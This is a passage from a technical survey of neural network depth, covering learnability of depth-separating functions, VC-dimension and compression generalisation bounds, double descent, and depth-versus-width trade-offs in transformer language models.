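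As with parity, the target affects the gradient only through its correlation with the functions g. At ordinary starting weights these functions vary gently, so a network with two hidden layers can approximate them. A target that such networks cannot approximate even slightly must therefore be almost uncorrelated with every g. Telgarsky's sawtooth is one example, because its teeth alternate so quickly that they cancel when we average them against a gently varying function. Gradient descent cannot learn a sawtooth with enough teeth, even in a deep network that can represent it.

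The functions that separate deep from shallow networks most sharply can also be the hardest for deep networks to learn, which complicates the case for depth. If a deep network can be trained to learn a function, a shallower one can probably capture part of it. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz suggest that shallow networks often do fairly well on real data and deeper ones do better. The speech and image experiments described earlier fit that pattern.

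The 2021 theorem assumes exact gradients, so it does not cover stochastic gradient descent. It also assumes smooth activations and a fixed number of inputs. It does not apply to Eldan and Shamir's function or the ball, because a single hidden layer seems able to approximate both slightly better than a constant. Some functions that need another layer could therefore still be learnable.

### Staircases

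A hard function can become learnable if it comes with easier parts. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, write bits as +1 and −1, so that the parity of several bits is simply their product. Their main example is

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂…x₁₀.

They trained a residual ReLU network with five layers of width 40 on this sum, using 30 random bits as inputs. They then trained the same network, with the same settings, on the last product alone. The network learned the sum almost perfectly but made no progress on the single product.

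Finding the single product means choosing ten of the 30 inputs, which gives about 30 million possibilities, and getting nine inputs right helps no more than getting none right. In the sum, x₁ is itself correlated with the label, so the network can find it from the gradient. Once it has x₁, it can find x₁x₂ by combining x₁ with one of the other 29 inputs. Finding all ten terms this way takes at most 30 + 29 + … + 21 = 255 comparisons. When Abbe and colleagues tracked how strongly the output contained each product, the shorter products appeared first.

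They also proved that a network with random connections and squaring neurons can learn any function with this step-by-step structure if it is trained one layer at a time. The time and number of examples required are polynomial in the number of inputs, the number of terms and a bound on the terms' coefficients. One hidden layer of 55 ReLU neurons can represent the staircase sum by computing each parity separately, so the result does not show that the staircase needs depth.

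### Learning with a second hidden layer

To show that depth helps with training, theorists need a function that a deeper network provably learns and a shallower one cannot approximate. Safran and Lee (2021), in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, found the first example using the ball function from earlier separations between one hidden layer and two. Their network has a hidden layer of sigmoidal neurons, followed by a neuron that clips the result to between 0 and 1. Gradient descent on this network learns the ball function to any accuracy in polynomial time. Without the clipping neuron, a network with one hidden layer cannot match this accuracy on the same data unless its width is exponential.

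The hidden layer in this proof keeps its random weights, so training adjusts only the final neuron. Safran and Lee acknowledge that their network does not strictly have two hidden layers, because no weights follow the clipping. The guarantee is also weak because it requires on the order of d³⁶ examples, according to Nichani, Damian and Lee (2023) in *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks*.

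In *Depth Separation with Multilayer Mean-Field Networks* (2023), Ren, Zhou and Ge trained both layers. Their target is max(0, 1 − |x|), a cone that one hidden layer cannot approximate efficiently under a suitable distribution of inputs. The first layer learns a multiple of the distance |x|, and the second learns how the output depends on it. This works because the first layer's neurons are spread symmetrically over all directions, which makes their average output proportional to |x|. The network passes only this average to the second layer.

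Nichani and colleagues used a target that applies a ReLU to a less symmetrical feature, a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs. The first hidden layer stays random, one large gradient step on the second layer finds approximately the right sum, and further training adjusts the output weights. This training uses a number of examples polynomial in d. For a network with one hidden layer to approximate the function equally well, its width or the size of its weights must grow faster than any polynomial in d.

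### Deeper hierarchies

Proofs for more than two hidden layers have appeared only recently. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a deep convolutional network, trained one layer at a time, can learn the artificial data with classes, symbols and synonyms described earlier. It needs roughly as many examples as the earlier experiments had suggested. The label must be correlated with the lowest-level parts, since otherwise the first layer has nothing to learn from. This agrees with the experiments in which deep networks failed when every pair of symbols was equally common in every class. The claim that shallow networks need exponentially more examples remains a conjecture.

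Another way to provide easier steps is to label them. In an experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, each input was a set of pictures of sloping lines, and the label was the parity of their directions. As the number of pictures per input grew, training on this label alone stopped making progress. Also labeling each line's direction made training much faster. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) proves that residual networks trained layer by layer can learn hierarchies of any polynomial depth if the examples include labels for the intermediate concepts, such as wheels and windows as well as cars.

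In July 2026, Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, proved the first separation that includes training between networks of any constant depth and networks whose depth grows with log₂ d. Their function needs no extra labels, because it contains its own easier steps. For d = 8, with inputs of +1 or −1, it is

f(x) = (1/√3) · [ ½(x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈) + (1/√2)(x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈) + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈ ].

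The coefficients make the two-input terms, the four-input terms and the product of all eight inputs each contribute a third of the function's mean square. In the general version, the inputs can be paired in any order, so the network has to learn which ones are grouped together.

Training starts with products of up to two inputs and adjusts a single weight for each to reduce the squared error. Since different products are uncorrelated on random inputs, a product that appears in f gets a weight close to its coefficient, here about 0.29, and all others get a weight near zero. A threshold then removes the products with small weights, leaving the four correct pairs out of 28 possible pairs.

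The next layer multiplies these results by one another and by the inputs. It forms x₁x₂x₃x₄ as the product of x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, and the layer after that combines the two four-input products. The same term can arise in several ways. For instance, x₁x₂ times x₁x₂x₃x₄ is x₃x₄ again, because every input squared is 1. Adjusting one weight at a time prevents duplicates, because after one copy has accounted for a term, no error is left for another copy to correct.

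With 1,024 inputs, this method tests about 2.1 million products in each of 11 layers, while there are 2^1024 possible products. If the function were just the product of all the inputs, the method would find nothing in the first layer, as with an unknown parity.

### Why constant depth fails

To prove the lower bound, Ren, Wang and Lee show that a constant-depth network behaves like a low-degree polynomial. If its weights are small, each neuron's weighted sum usually stays close to its average. Over this narrow range, a polynomial whose degree is a power of log d can closely approximate a smooth activation function. The degrees multiply from layer to layer, but with a constant number of layers their product is still only a power of log d, far below √d when d is large. With log₂ d layers, the product reaches d even if each layer only doubles the degree.

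Products of at least √d inputs make up at least a third of the target's mean square. A polynomial of degree below √d is uncorrelated with all of these products, so it cannot reproduce any of that part. The theorem shows that, for large enough d, a constant-depth network has a root-mean-square error of at least ¼, compared with 1 for always outputting 0.

The result also suggests a way to resolve the paradox. A shallow network can learn the pairs and so does somewhat better than guessing, which gives training a starting point, but it cannot closely approximate the whole function.

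The theorem depends on the restriction to small weights. One hidden layer of ReLU neurons can compute each product as a parity, so d·log₂ d neurons are enough for the whole function, or 24 for d = 8. The theorem does not cover that network, because its weights are too large and ReLU is not smooth. The theorem limits the factor by which a layer's weights can lengthen its input. For one hidden layer and a million inputs, the limit is less than 1.03, although it grows slowly with d. The trained deep network can be rewritten to satisfy the same restrictions, apart from the limit on depth, so the comparison is fair on those terms. However, it shows an advantage for depth only among networks with restricted weights, not in the number of neurons alone.

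The training procedure is also far from ordinary practice, because it uses layers that multiply their inputs directly, adjusts one weight at a time and finishes each layer before starting the next. The guarantee holds with a polynomial number of examples, but that number grows roughly as d¹⁰, ignoring logarithmic factors. It is still not known whether ordinary gradient descent on all layers of a standard network can achieve the same separation.

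## Whether extra layers cause overfitting

Statisticians long expected large networks to overfit, because a class of functions rich enough to fit any labels can also fit noise. Extra layers make the class richer, so by this reasoning a deeper network needs more examples.

The standard measure of richness is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. It is the largest number m for which functions in the class can label some set of m points with 0s and 1s in all 2^m possible ways. For example, a single threshold neuron with two inputs divides the plane along a straight line. It can label the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but it cannot label any four points in all sixteen ways. (On the corners of a square, it cannot produce exclusive-or.) Its VC dimension is therefore 3, the same as its number of parameters. But the two numbers can differ greatly. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*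 (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of the functions sin(αx), which have a single parameter, α, but an infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough wave can match any labels on suitably chosen points.

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis showed in 1971 that if the VC dimension is finite and there are enough examples, the training error of every function in the class is probably close to its error on new examples, whatever distribution the examples come from. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension.

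Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, applied the theory to networks of threshold neurons. Suppose a network has W weights and N neurons, and it classifies all but a share ε/2 of its training examples correctly. It will then almost certainly classify all but a share ε of new examples correctly, provided that the number of training examples is at least

(32W/ε) · ln(32N/ε).

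Baum and Haussler considered the constant 32 an overestimate. Without the constant and the logarithm, the formula becomes W/ε, or ten examples per weight for 90% accuracy. Engineers already used this rule of thumb, and it reportedly worked fairly well in practice. By this rule, AlexNet's 60 million parameters would have required 600 million pictures, but ImageNet supplied only about a million.

### What depth does to the VC dimension

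For threshold neurons, the VC dimension is at most of order W·log W at any depth. ReLU networks are different. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that their VC dimension is at most of order

W·L·log W,

where L is the number of hidden layers plus one for the output. They also constructed networks that reach order W·L·log(W/L), so the bound is nearly exact. With the same number of parameters, a network with 19 hidden layers can thus fit arbitrary labels on roughly ten times as many points as a network with one.

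The construction divides the points into groups and stores each group's labels as the binary digits of one number in the weights. The first layer selects the number for a point's group, and the later layers extract its digits until they reach the point's label. More layers can extract more digits, so each weight can hold more labels. The narrow networks that imitate wide ones, described earlier, use a similar trick.

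A network with 1 million parameters and nine hidden layers (L = 10) can have a VC dimension of about 200 million, ignoring the constant factor. The general guarantee limits the gap between training error and error on new examples to roughly the square root of the ratio of the VC dimension to the number of examples. For 50,000 examples, this is √4,000, or about 63. An error rate can never exceed 1, so this limit gives no information. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 20 billion examples. Making the network shallower hardly helps, because with one hidden layer and 50,000 examples the limit is still about 28.

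A network may do well on real data even when the guarantee is empty, because the theory covers every possible distribution of examples, including the least favourable ones.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested networks of about this size on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures in ten classes. They trained each network once with the true labels and once with random labels. The table gives the results without weight decay or random cropping, two common ways to reduce overfitting. With the true labels, every network in the table fitted all its training pictures.

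| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 neurons | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 neurons | 1.21 million | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

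Any guarantee that depends only on the class of functions and the number of examples must set the same limit on the gap between training and test accuracy, whether the labels are true or random. With random labels, the gap was about 90 percentage points, so the limit cannot be lower than that. Yet with true labels, the Inception network's gap was only 14 points.

Ordinary training fitted the random labels with the same settings as the true ones, and took longer only by a small constant factor. It can therefore reach more than a small, simple part of what a network can represent. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every label, while the test error rose steadily with the share of wrong labels.

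Hornik and colleagues had already shown that one hidden layer is enough to memorise examples. Zhang and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer needs only 2n + d parameters to memorise n different examples with d inputs each. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures of 3,072 numbers each, that is about 103,000 parameters. Using a shallow network therefore does not prevent memorisation.

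The two fully connected networks overfit heavily, classifying all the training pictures correctly but only about half the test pictures. However, the network with three hidden layers was slightly more accurate than the one with a single layer, despite having more parameters. Regularisation explains only part of the convolutional networks' success, since the Inception network reached 85.75% test accuracy without weight decay or random cropping and 89.05% with both.

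### Double descent

Textbooks plot error on new examples against model size as a U-shaped curve. Models that are too small miss real patterns and models that are too large fit noise, so the best size lies in between. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that after rising, the error can fall again as models grow even larger.

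In one experiment, Belkin and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST digits and varied the layer's width. Each example has ten target values, one for each digit from 0 to 9, so there are 40,000 values to fit. A network with about 50 hidden neurons has that many parameters, and at roughly this width the networks began to fit their training examples perfectly. Test error was high around this point and fell as the layer became wider, a pattern they named double descent.

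When a network can only just fit its examples, very few functions are available to it, and the one found in training may have to swing wildly between the examples. A wider network can fit them perfectly in many ways, and training can settle on a smoother function. Belkin and colleagues illustrated this by fitting ten points on a graph with ReLU neurons, using random hidden weights and the smallest output weights that fit the points. The norm of the output weights, adjusted for the number of neurons, was about 695 with 40 neurons and 159 with 4,000, and the function with 4,000 neurons was visibly smoother.

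In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found the same pattern in residual networks, convolutional networks and transformers. The peak was clearest when they deliberately mislabelled some pictures. With correct labels, the test error of residual networks still peaked on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 it only levelled off for a while. They argue that the peak occurs when the number of examples is about the most that the training procedure can fit with almost no error. That limit depends on training time as well as network size.

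These results refute the idea that more parameters must eventually mean more overfitting. But both groups added parameters by widening their neural networks. Nakkiran and colleagues kept their residual networks at 18 layers and their transformers at six encoder and six decoder layers, so their curves do not show the effect of adding layers.

### Error that rises with depth

Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2020), in *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*, varied depth instead. They trained residual networks of up to 100 layers on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images for 500 passes through the data. All the networks fitted their training images perfectly. Widening the networks reduced the test error. At each of the three widths they tried, adding layers reduced the test loss at first but increased it beyond a certain depth.

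Nichani and colleagues blamed the capacity of their deep networks rather than optimisation, because these networks, unlike the plain networks that degraded with depth, did fit their training data. Capacity cannot be the whole explanation, because widening a network also increases it. Depth probably changes which solution training reaches among the many that fit the data perfectly.

Using 250 pictures of planes and 250 of trucks, they found the same curve in the infinite-width limit, where the random starting weights no longer matter. To study the cause, they removed the activation functions. In the limit, such a network compares two pictures by multiplying their pixels in pairs, one from each picture, and taking a weighted sum of the products. Depth changes only the weights in this sum.

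Suppose each picture is a single row of pixels, and the network averages over all positions before its output. Without convolutional layers, all pairs of pixels, one from each picture, have equal weight, so the comparison depends only on each picture's total brightness. A convolutional layer replaces each pair's weight with the sum of its own weight and those of the pairs one step to the left and right. Some of these neighbours are missing near the edges, which affects pairs of distant positions more, so their weights grow more slowly. In a row of 32 pixels, pairs 16 positions apart eventually lose about 0.8% of their weight per layer relative to pairs at the same position. After enough layers, only pairs at the same position count, and the comparison no longer reflects how different parts of a picture relate. The best depth lies between these extremes. This mechanism describes linear networks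 that learn no features, so it may not explain what went wrong in the residual networks.

The 1,202-layer residual network described earlier is an older example. It fitted its training pictures almost perfectly but did worse on new ones than the 110-layer network. Switching off random blocks during training, or redesigning the blocks, let networks of similar depth outperform the 110-layer one. The depth at which error starts to rise therefore depends on the network's design and training, not just on the amount of data.

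### When depth reduces the need for examples

Depth can also push a network towards simpler functions. A linear network multiplies its input by one matrix per layer. If each of ten layers preserves one direction of the input and halves another, the whole network shrinks the second direction to 1/1,024 of its length, so the output depends almost entirely on the first. The rank of the network's overall matrix is the number of independent directions that affect the output. In 2021, Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that deeper networks are biased towards solutions of low rank.

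Such a bias is useful if the right answer depends on only a few combinations of the inputs, and harmful if it depends on many. Nichani and colleagues note that studies of this kind had not explicitly connected the biases they found to accuracy on new examples.

In *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues (2024) proved that an extra layer can reduce the number of training examples needed. They studied networks of any width, trained by methods that fit the data well while keeping the sum of squared weights small, as weight decay does. For certain functions of 2d inputs, such a method with two hidden layers can reach any error ε using a number of examples polynomial in d and 1/ε. With one hidden layer, it needs a number exponential in d to get below even a fixed error.

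With one hidden layer, a network that approximates the function well must have an exponentially large sum of squared weights. A network that merely fits the training examples can have a much smaller sum, which grows only moderately with the number of examples. The method therefore selects a network that fits the examples but does not approximate the function, unless the number of examples is exponentially large. With two hidden layers, a network with a small sum can approximate the function well, and earlier theorems show that networks with small sums generalise from a moderate number of examples.

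Parkinson and colleagues proved that if this approach can learn a function from polynomially many examples with one hidden layer, it can also do so with two. The second layer may increase the number of examples needed, but not from polynomial to exponential.

The theorem assumes that training finds a network with nearly the smallest possible sum. The functions it uses come from earlier proofs that a second hidden layer can exponentially reduce the number of neurons needed. As the previous section showed, functions that separate depths sharply can be hard for gradient descent to learn, so training may not find such a network.

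Nakhleh and Nowak also limit the weights rather than the number of neurons, but they use the norm that adds up products of weights along paths through the network. They give an upper limit on how well ReLU networks with a bounded norm can match random labels. In many cases this limit grows only slowly with depth, and for networks with a single input it does not grow at all. So if the norm stays small, a deep network may not need many more examples than a shallow one.

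### A preference for simple functions

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that neither the random-label experiment nor double descent is mysterious. In his view, a model can be as flexible as we like if it is biased towards simple functions among those that fit the data. For example, we can fit a polynomial of degree 15 and penalise the higher powers more heavily. The result is a straight line if the data lie on one, but the polynomial can still use the higher powers when the data require them. In his tests on three kinds of curve, this polynomial did at least as well as ordinary polynomials of degree 2 and 15, whether there were few examples or many.

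He bases the formal argument on a bound that is decades old. Before seeing the data, we give every function h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

error on new examples ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where n is the number of training examples. The bound does not depend on how many functions the network could represent, only on the weight of the one that training found. If we give more weight to functions with short descriptions, a function that takes C bits to store has ln(1/P(h)) of at most C·ln 2 + 2·ln C.

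Applied to 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the formula gives:

| Trained network | Bits | Amount added to the training error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million parameters, stored in full | 32 million | 14.9 |
| Any network that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten classes | typically at least 166,000 | at least 1.07 |
| A network that compresses to one kilobyte | 8,000 | 0.24 |

Unlike the VC bound, this one distinguishes true labels from random ones. Random labels cannot be compressed, so neither can a network that has memorised them, and the bound rightly guarantees nothing. For a network trained on true labels, the guarantee depends on how far we can compress the network. Wilson cites a result by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, who guaranteed an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

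Wilson also reports that larger networks often compress to smaller files after training than smaller networks do. Why this happens is an open question. One suggestion is that simple solutions occupy a greater share of the possible parameter settings in a large network, so training is more likely to find one. In support, Wilson cites an experiment in which researchers drew parameters at random until a setting fit the data. The resulting networks were about as accurate on new examples as trained ones, which suggests that gradient descent is not the main source of the bias toward simple solutions. In 2025, Chris Mingard and colleagues also used a Bayesian analysis to argue that neural networks have a built-in bias toward functions with short descriptions.

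Sterkenburg and colleagues object that these accounts leave out a step. Classical theory proves that a small class of functions generalises, whether or not the individual functions in it are simple. They know of no comparable theorem that a simple function predicts better than a complicated one. Simplicity also depends on the language used, since a function with a short description in one language can have a long one in another. They accept that compression bounds can give guarantees, but only if the functions that fit the data are compressible under the chosen weights. Calling this assumption about the data Occam's razor does not justify it.

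The objection concerns the explanation of why a network trained on photographs turns out to be compressible at all, not the bound itself, which is a theorem and can certify a network after training. Wilson answers partly with evidence that both neural networks and real-world data favour short descriptions. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider other answers, for instance that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in them, but do not endorse any.

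This debate has little to do with depth in particular. A general preference for simple functions may explain why a network with a million parameters can learn from 50,000 pictures, but it does not predict that test error will fall as networks get wider and eventually rise as they get deeper, as it did in Nichani and colleagues' experiments.

### Text seen once and text repeated

The networks in the image experiments trained on small data sets for hundreds or thousands of passes. Language models train on most of their text only about once, so overfitting is hardly a concern. A model's loss on each new batch, measured before its parameters change, estimates its loss on unseen text, because the model cannot have memorised the batch unless it has already trained on a near copy. In a single pass, adding blocks may waste computation or make training harder, but it cannot create a large gap between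 the loss on training text and the loss on new text.

Wilson also points out that many language models do not have more parameters than training examples. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. It suggests this may be because early stopping and similar ways of limiting overfitting can remove the peak in test error.

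Memorisation becomes possible again when a model trains on the same text many times. Nakkiran and colleagues trained translation models for 80,000 updates on small collections of sentences, which meant using each sentence repeatedly. Larger collections usually gave better results. But at some widths, a model trained on 18,000 sentences did worse on new sentences than a model of the same size trained on 4,000. The model could easily memorise the smaller collection, but the larger one was close to the limit of what it could memorise, which is where test error peaks in double descent.

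The number of passes through the training data also mattered. In experiments on images, some of them mislabeled, networks barely large enough to fit the data did best when training stopped early. For much larger networks, test error fell, rose and then fell again as training continued, so stopping in the middle could be the worst choice. The effect of depth is harder to judge for repeated text, because the translation models differed in width but all had the same number of layers.

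## Whether a fixed budget is better spent on layers or on width

People on both sides of the debate assume that a network's shape matters. A third position is that shape hardly matters, because accuracy depends on the number of parameters and not on how they are arranged. The evidence for this position comes mostly from language models, since researchers can train transformers of many shapes on the same text and compare their loss.

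To compare shapes fairly, we need to know what each one costs. A transformer block has two parts. Attention, which collects information from earlier tokens, uses four matrices of w² parameters each, where w is the width. The feed-forward part is a small network with one hidden layer, usually of 4w neurons, so it has about 8w² parameters. A model with L blocks therefore has about

12·L·w²

parameters, leaving out the embedding table, which stores a vector for each token. With 32 blocks of width 4,096, that is 6.4 billion. With 64 blocks of width 2,816, it is 6.1 billion. Doubling the number of layers thus means giving up about 30% of the width.

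In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters, with shapes ranging from 6 layers of width 4,288 to 207 layers of width 768. The 6-layer model's loss was within 3% of the loss of a model with 48 layers of width 1,600. Only models with fewer than two layers or extreme ratios of depth to width clearly departed from the overall trend.

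A 3% gap still matters, though. In the same experiments, doubling the number of parameters lowered the loss by about 5%, so we would expect a model with a third fewer parameters to have a loss roughly 3% higher.

The finding also has limits. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), by Yi Tay and colleagues, largely confirmed it for the initial training on general text, but found that depth had an unusually strong effect after further training on specific tasks. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports that transformers for images and mathematics did best when their width was about five times their number of layers, at most a tenth of the ratio for language. At that ratio, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters would have about 170 layers of width 850.

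### How much depth a given width can use

In *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention*, Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020) argued that a network's shape matters more than the overall trend suggests. Their theory uses separation rank to measure how well a network can relate two halves of its input. A function's separation rank is the smallest number of terms needed to write it as a sum, where each term is a function of the first half multiplied by a function of the second. If the rank is 1, neither half affects how the output depends on the other, except by scaling it. Checking whether two words from a vocabulary of 1,000 are the same has a rank of 1,000, because it takes one product for each word.

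The proof covers a simplified transformer that has only attention layers and omits the usual normalisation and activation functions. Each layer multiplies three copies of its input, so the number of factors triples with every layer. While the depth L is below log₃ w, where w is the width, the logarithm of the separation rank grows roughly like 3^L, and a shallower network would need an enormous width to match it. Beyond that depth, the vectors passed between layers have too few entries to make full use of the extra factors. The logarithm of the rank then grows only in proportion to L·w, so adding layers no longer has a clear advantage over adding width.

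To test this on ordinary transformers, Levine and colleagues trained models with 6 to 48 layers and up to 600 million parameters. At each size, they compared deeper and shallower versions. Among small models, the deeper ones did worse, which the theory had not predicted. Among larger models, they did better. The width at which the next depth became worthwhile closely followed

ln w = 5.04 + 0.0555·L.

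By this formula, each doubling of the width makes about 12 more layers useful, whereas the simplified theory predicts less than one. The experiments therefore support the logarithmic form of the rule but don't explain why the increase is so much larger than predicted.

Levine and colleagues also used the formula to recommend shapes for much larger models. For 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, it gives 80 layers instead of the 96 that OpenAI used. For a trillion parameters, it gives 95 layers of width 30,100. These are large extrapolations, since GPT-3 is nearly 300 times as large as the largest model in the experiments.

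### Depth and new combinations of words

A model's average loss on text may hide differences in specific abilities, such as compositional generalisation, the ability to understand familiar words or phrases in new combinations. Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether depth improves this ability when the parameter count is held equal. They kept the width of the vectors between blocks fixed and offset the extra layers by shrinking the hidden layer inside each block. Their deeper models therefore also had a larger share of their parameters in attention, which could account for part of the effect of depth.

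| Parameters | Best number of layers | Perplexity with one layer, relative to the best |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 5 | 1.59 times |
| 134 million | 12 | 1.86 times |
| 374 million | 24 | 1.99 times |

Perplexity is e raised to the loss, which equals the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same loss. Adding a second layer produced most of the improvement, and going from two layers to four helped much less. Loss began to rise again once the hidden layer inside each block was narrower than the vectors entering it.

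After this general training, Petty and colleagues trained the models further on tasks such as translating sentences into logical formulas. In one test, the word "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject in the training sentences but as an object in the test sentences. Deeper models did better, but on three of the four tasks the improvement levelled off after two to six layers. Deeper models also predict text better, but that did not fully explain their advantage. When the researchers stopped each model's general training at the same perplexity, deeper models still did better, up to six layers.

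The improvement was almost entirely in handling familiar words in new roles. Even the deepest models usually failed when the sentence structure was new, for instance when clauses were nested more deeply than in training. This result gives little support to the argument that layers suit language because sentences are built from phrases. Since running time grows with the number of layers, Petty and colleagues recommended making transformers shallower than usual.

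### Why deeper models need different training settings

Comparisons between depths can be unfair if every model uses the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. AdamW, a common optimiser for language models, makes steps of about the same size whether the gradients are large or small. In a residual network, each step therefore changes the correction that each block adds by a similar amount. These changes tend to add up because neighbouring blocks receive similar gradients. With 64 blocks, the total change is about 32 times as large as with two, so a learning rate that works well for a shallow model can be too high for a deep one.

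In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared several ways to deal with this. Their preferred rule, CompleteP, divides each block's correction by the number of layers, L. The L corrections then add up to about the same total at any depth, so the learning rate can stay the same.

An older rule divides each correction by √L and lowers the learning rate in proportion to 1/√L. This also keeps the total change steady, but has a side effect. Suppose that a block multiplies its input by two weights, a and b. Changing both weights changes their product by

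b·Δa + a·Δb + Δa·Δb.

As the network gets deeper, the lower learning rate makes Δa and Δb smaller, and the last term shrinks faster than the other two. Each block then learns almost as if its output depended linearly on its weights, much as in the kernel limit described earlier. CompleteP avoids this because it does not reduce the step size.

In experiments with 2 to 128 layers, only CompleteP kept the best learning rate stable. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) derived a similar rule for many optimisers in *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling*. The rule worked on models like GPT-2, while standard settings often failed to carry over to larger models. The problem also occurs with optimisers other than AdamW. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) uses a newer optimiser that keeps the overall size of each weight matrix fixed, but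 still has to lower the learning rate with depth, in proportion to 1/√L.

Dey and colleagues then used CompleteP to look for the best shape. At each of three sizes, they trained models of seven to ten shapes on 20 tokens of text per parameter.

| Parameters | Best shape | Width divided by layers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 16 layers of width 512 | 32 |
| 300 million | 24 layers of width 1,024 | 43 |
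| 1.5 billion | 32 layers of width 1,984 | 62 |

The same shapes were best under CompleteP and μP, the earlier rule that adjusts training for width but not for depth. But under CompleteP, the loss rose much less when models were deeper than the best shape. At 1.5 billion parameters, a model could have about 96 layers (a width-to-layers ratio of 11.8) before the loss rose by 1%, compared with about 44 layers (a ratio of 38.7) under μP. CompleteP removed about half of the penalty for extreme depth. With 179 layers, the loss was 0.044 nats above the best under CompleteP and 0.084 under μP (a nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms).

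The best ratio of width to depth rose with model size, as it does in Levine and colleagues' recommendations. Dey and colleagues say that many developers have kept the ratio near 100, following the 2020 results of Kaplan's group. That ratio is too high for the models in this experiment but may be closer to the best one for larger models. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) estimates the effects of width and depth on the loss separately and concludes that DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla models were close to the best shape.

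### Sixty-four layers against thirty-two

In January 2026, Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, reported a much larger penalty for depth. They trained 30 transformers, including these:

| Approximate size | Layers and width | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 12 × 2,560 | 2.847 |
| 1 billion | 24 × 1,792 | 2.821 |
| 1 billion | 48 × 1,280 | 2.839 |
| 1 billion | 80 × 1,024 | 2.978 |
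| 3 billion | 16 × 3,840 | 2.553 |
| 3 billion | 40 × 2,432 | 2.519 |
| 3 billion | 72 × 1,792 | 2.681 |
| 7 billion | 32 × 4,096 | 2.298 |
| 7 billion | 64 × 2,816 | 2.417 |

At 1 billion parameters, going from 12 to 48 layers changed the loss by less than 0.03 nats, which supports the view that shape hardly matters within a broad range. But at 7 billion, the loss was 0.12 nats (about 5%) higher with 64 layers than with 32.

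The paper gives conflicting sizes for these two models. It lists the deeper one at 6.38 billion parameters in some places and 7.08 billion in another, and the wider one at 6.86 or 6.92 billion. The formula for transformer size, with the embedding tables added, agrees with the lower figures. If those are right, the deeper model was about 7% smaller. By Kaplan and colleagues' estimate of how loss depends on size, that difference explains only about 0.01 of the 0.12 nats.

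Fahim and Karim also used a single random seed, so they could not measure how much the loss varies from run to run. Levine and colleagues repeated 11 of their own runs, which were smaller, and found hardly any variation, which suggests that chance is not the main cause of the gap. Chance may matter more for another of Fahim and Karim's results, in which models of width 512 had a loss of 3.435 with 16 layers, 3.468 with 24 and 3.441 with 32.

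The learning rate is a more serious problem. It peaked at 0.0003 at every depth, and the models did not use CompleteP or a similar correction. Dey and colleagues' results suggest that this put the deeper models at a disadvantage, though probably one smaller than 5%. The 64-layer model's width is 44 times its number of layers. At 1.5 billion parameters, a model with that ratio stayed within 1% of the best loss even under μP, and a 179-layer model was less than 4% worse than the best. The penalty could be greater at 7 billion parameters, or if 0.0003 was an especially poor choice for the deeper model. Finding out would require tuning the learning rate separately for each depth.

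Fahim and Karim blame gradients that weaken as they travel back to the early layers. They measured this decline, but weak gradients do not necessarily slow learning with AdamW, which largely compensates for their size. They also propose that the loss starts to rise beyond a critical depth of about 2.43·ln w, where w is the width. This gives 19 layers for a width of 2,432, but their best model of that width has 40 layers and is also the best of all their 3-billion-parameter models.

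### How deep released models are

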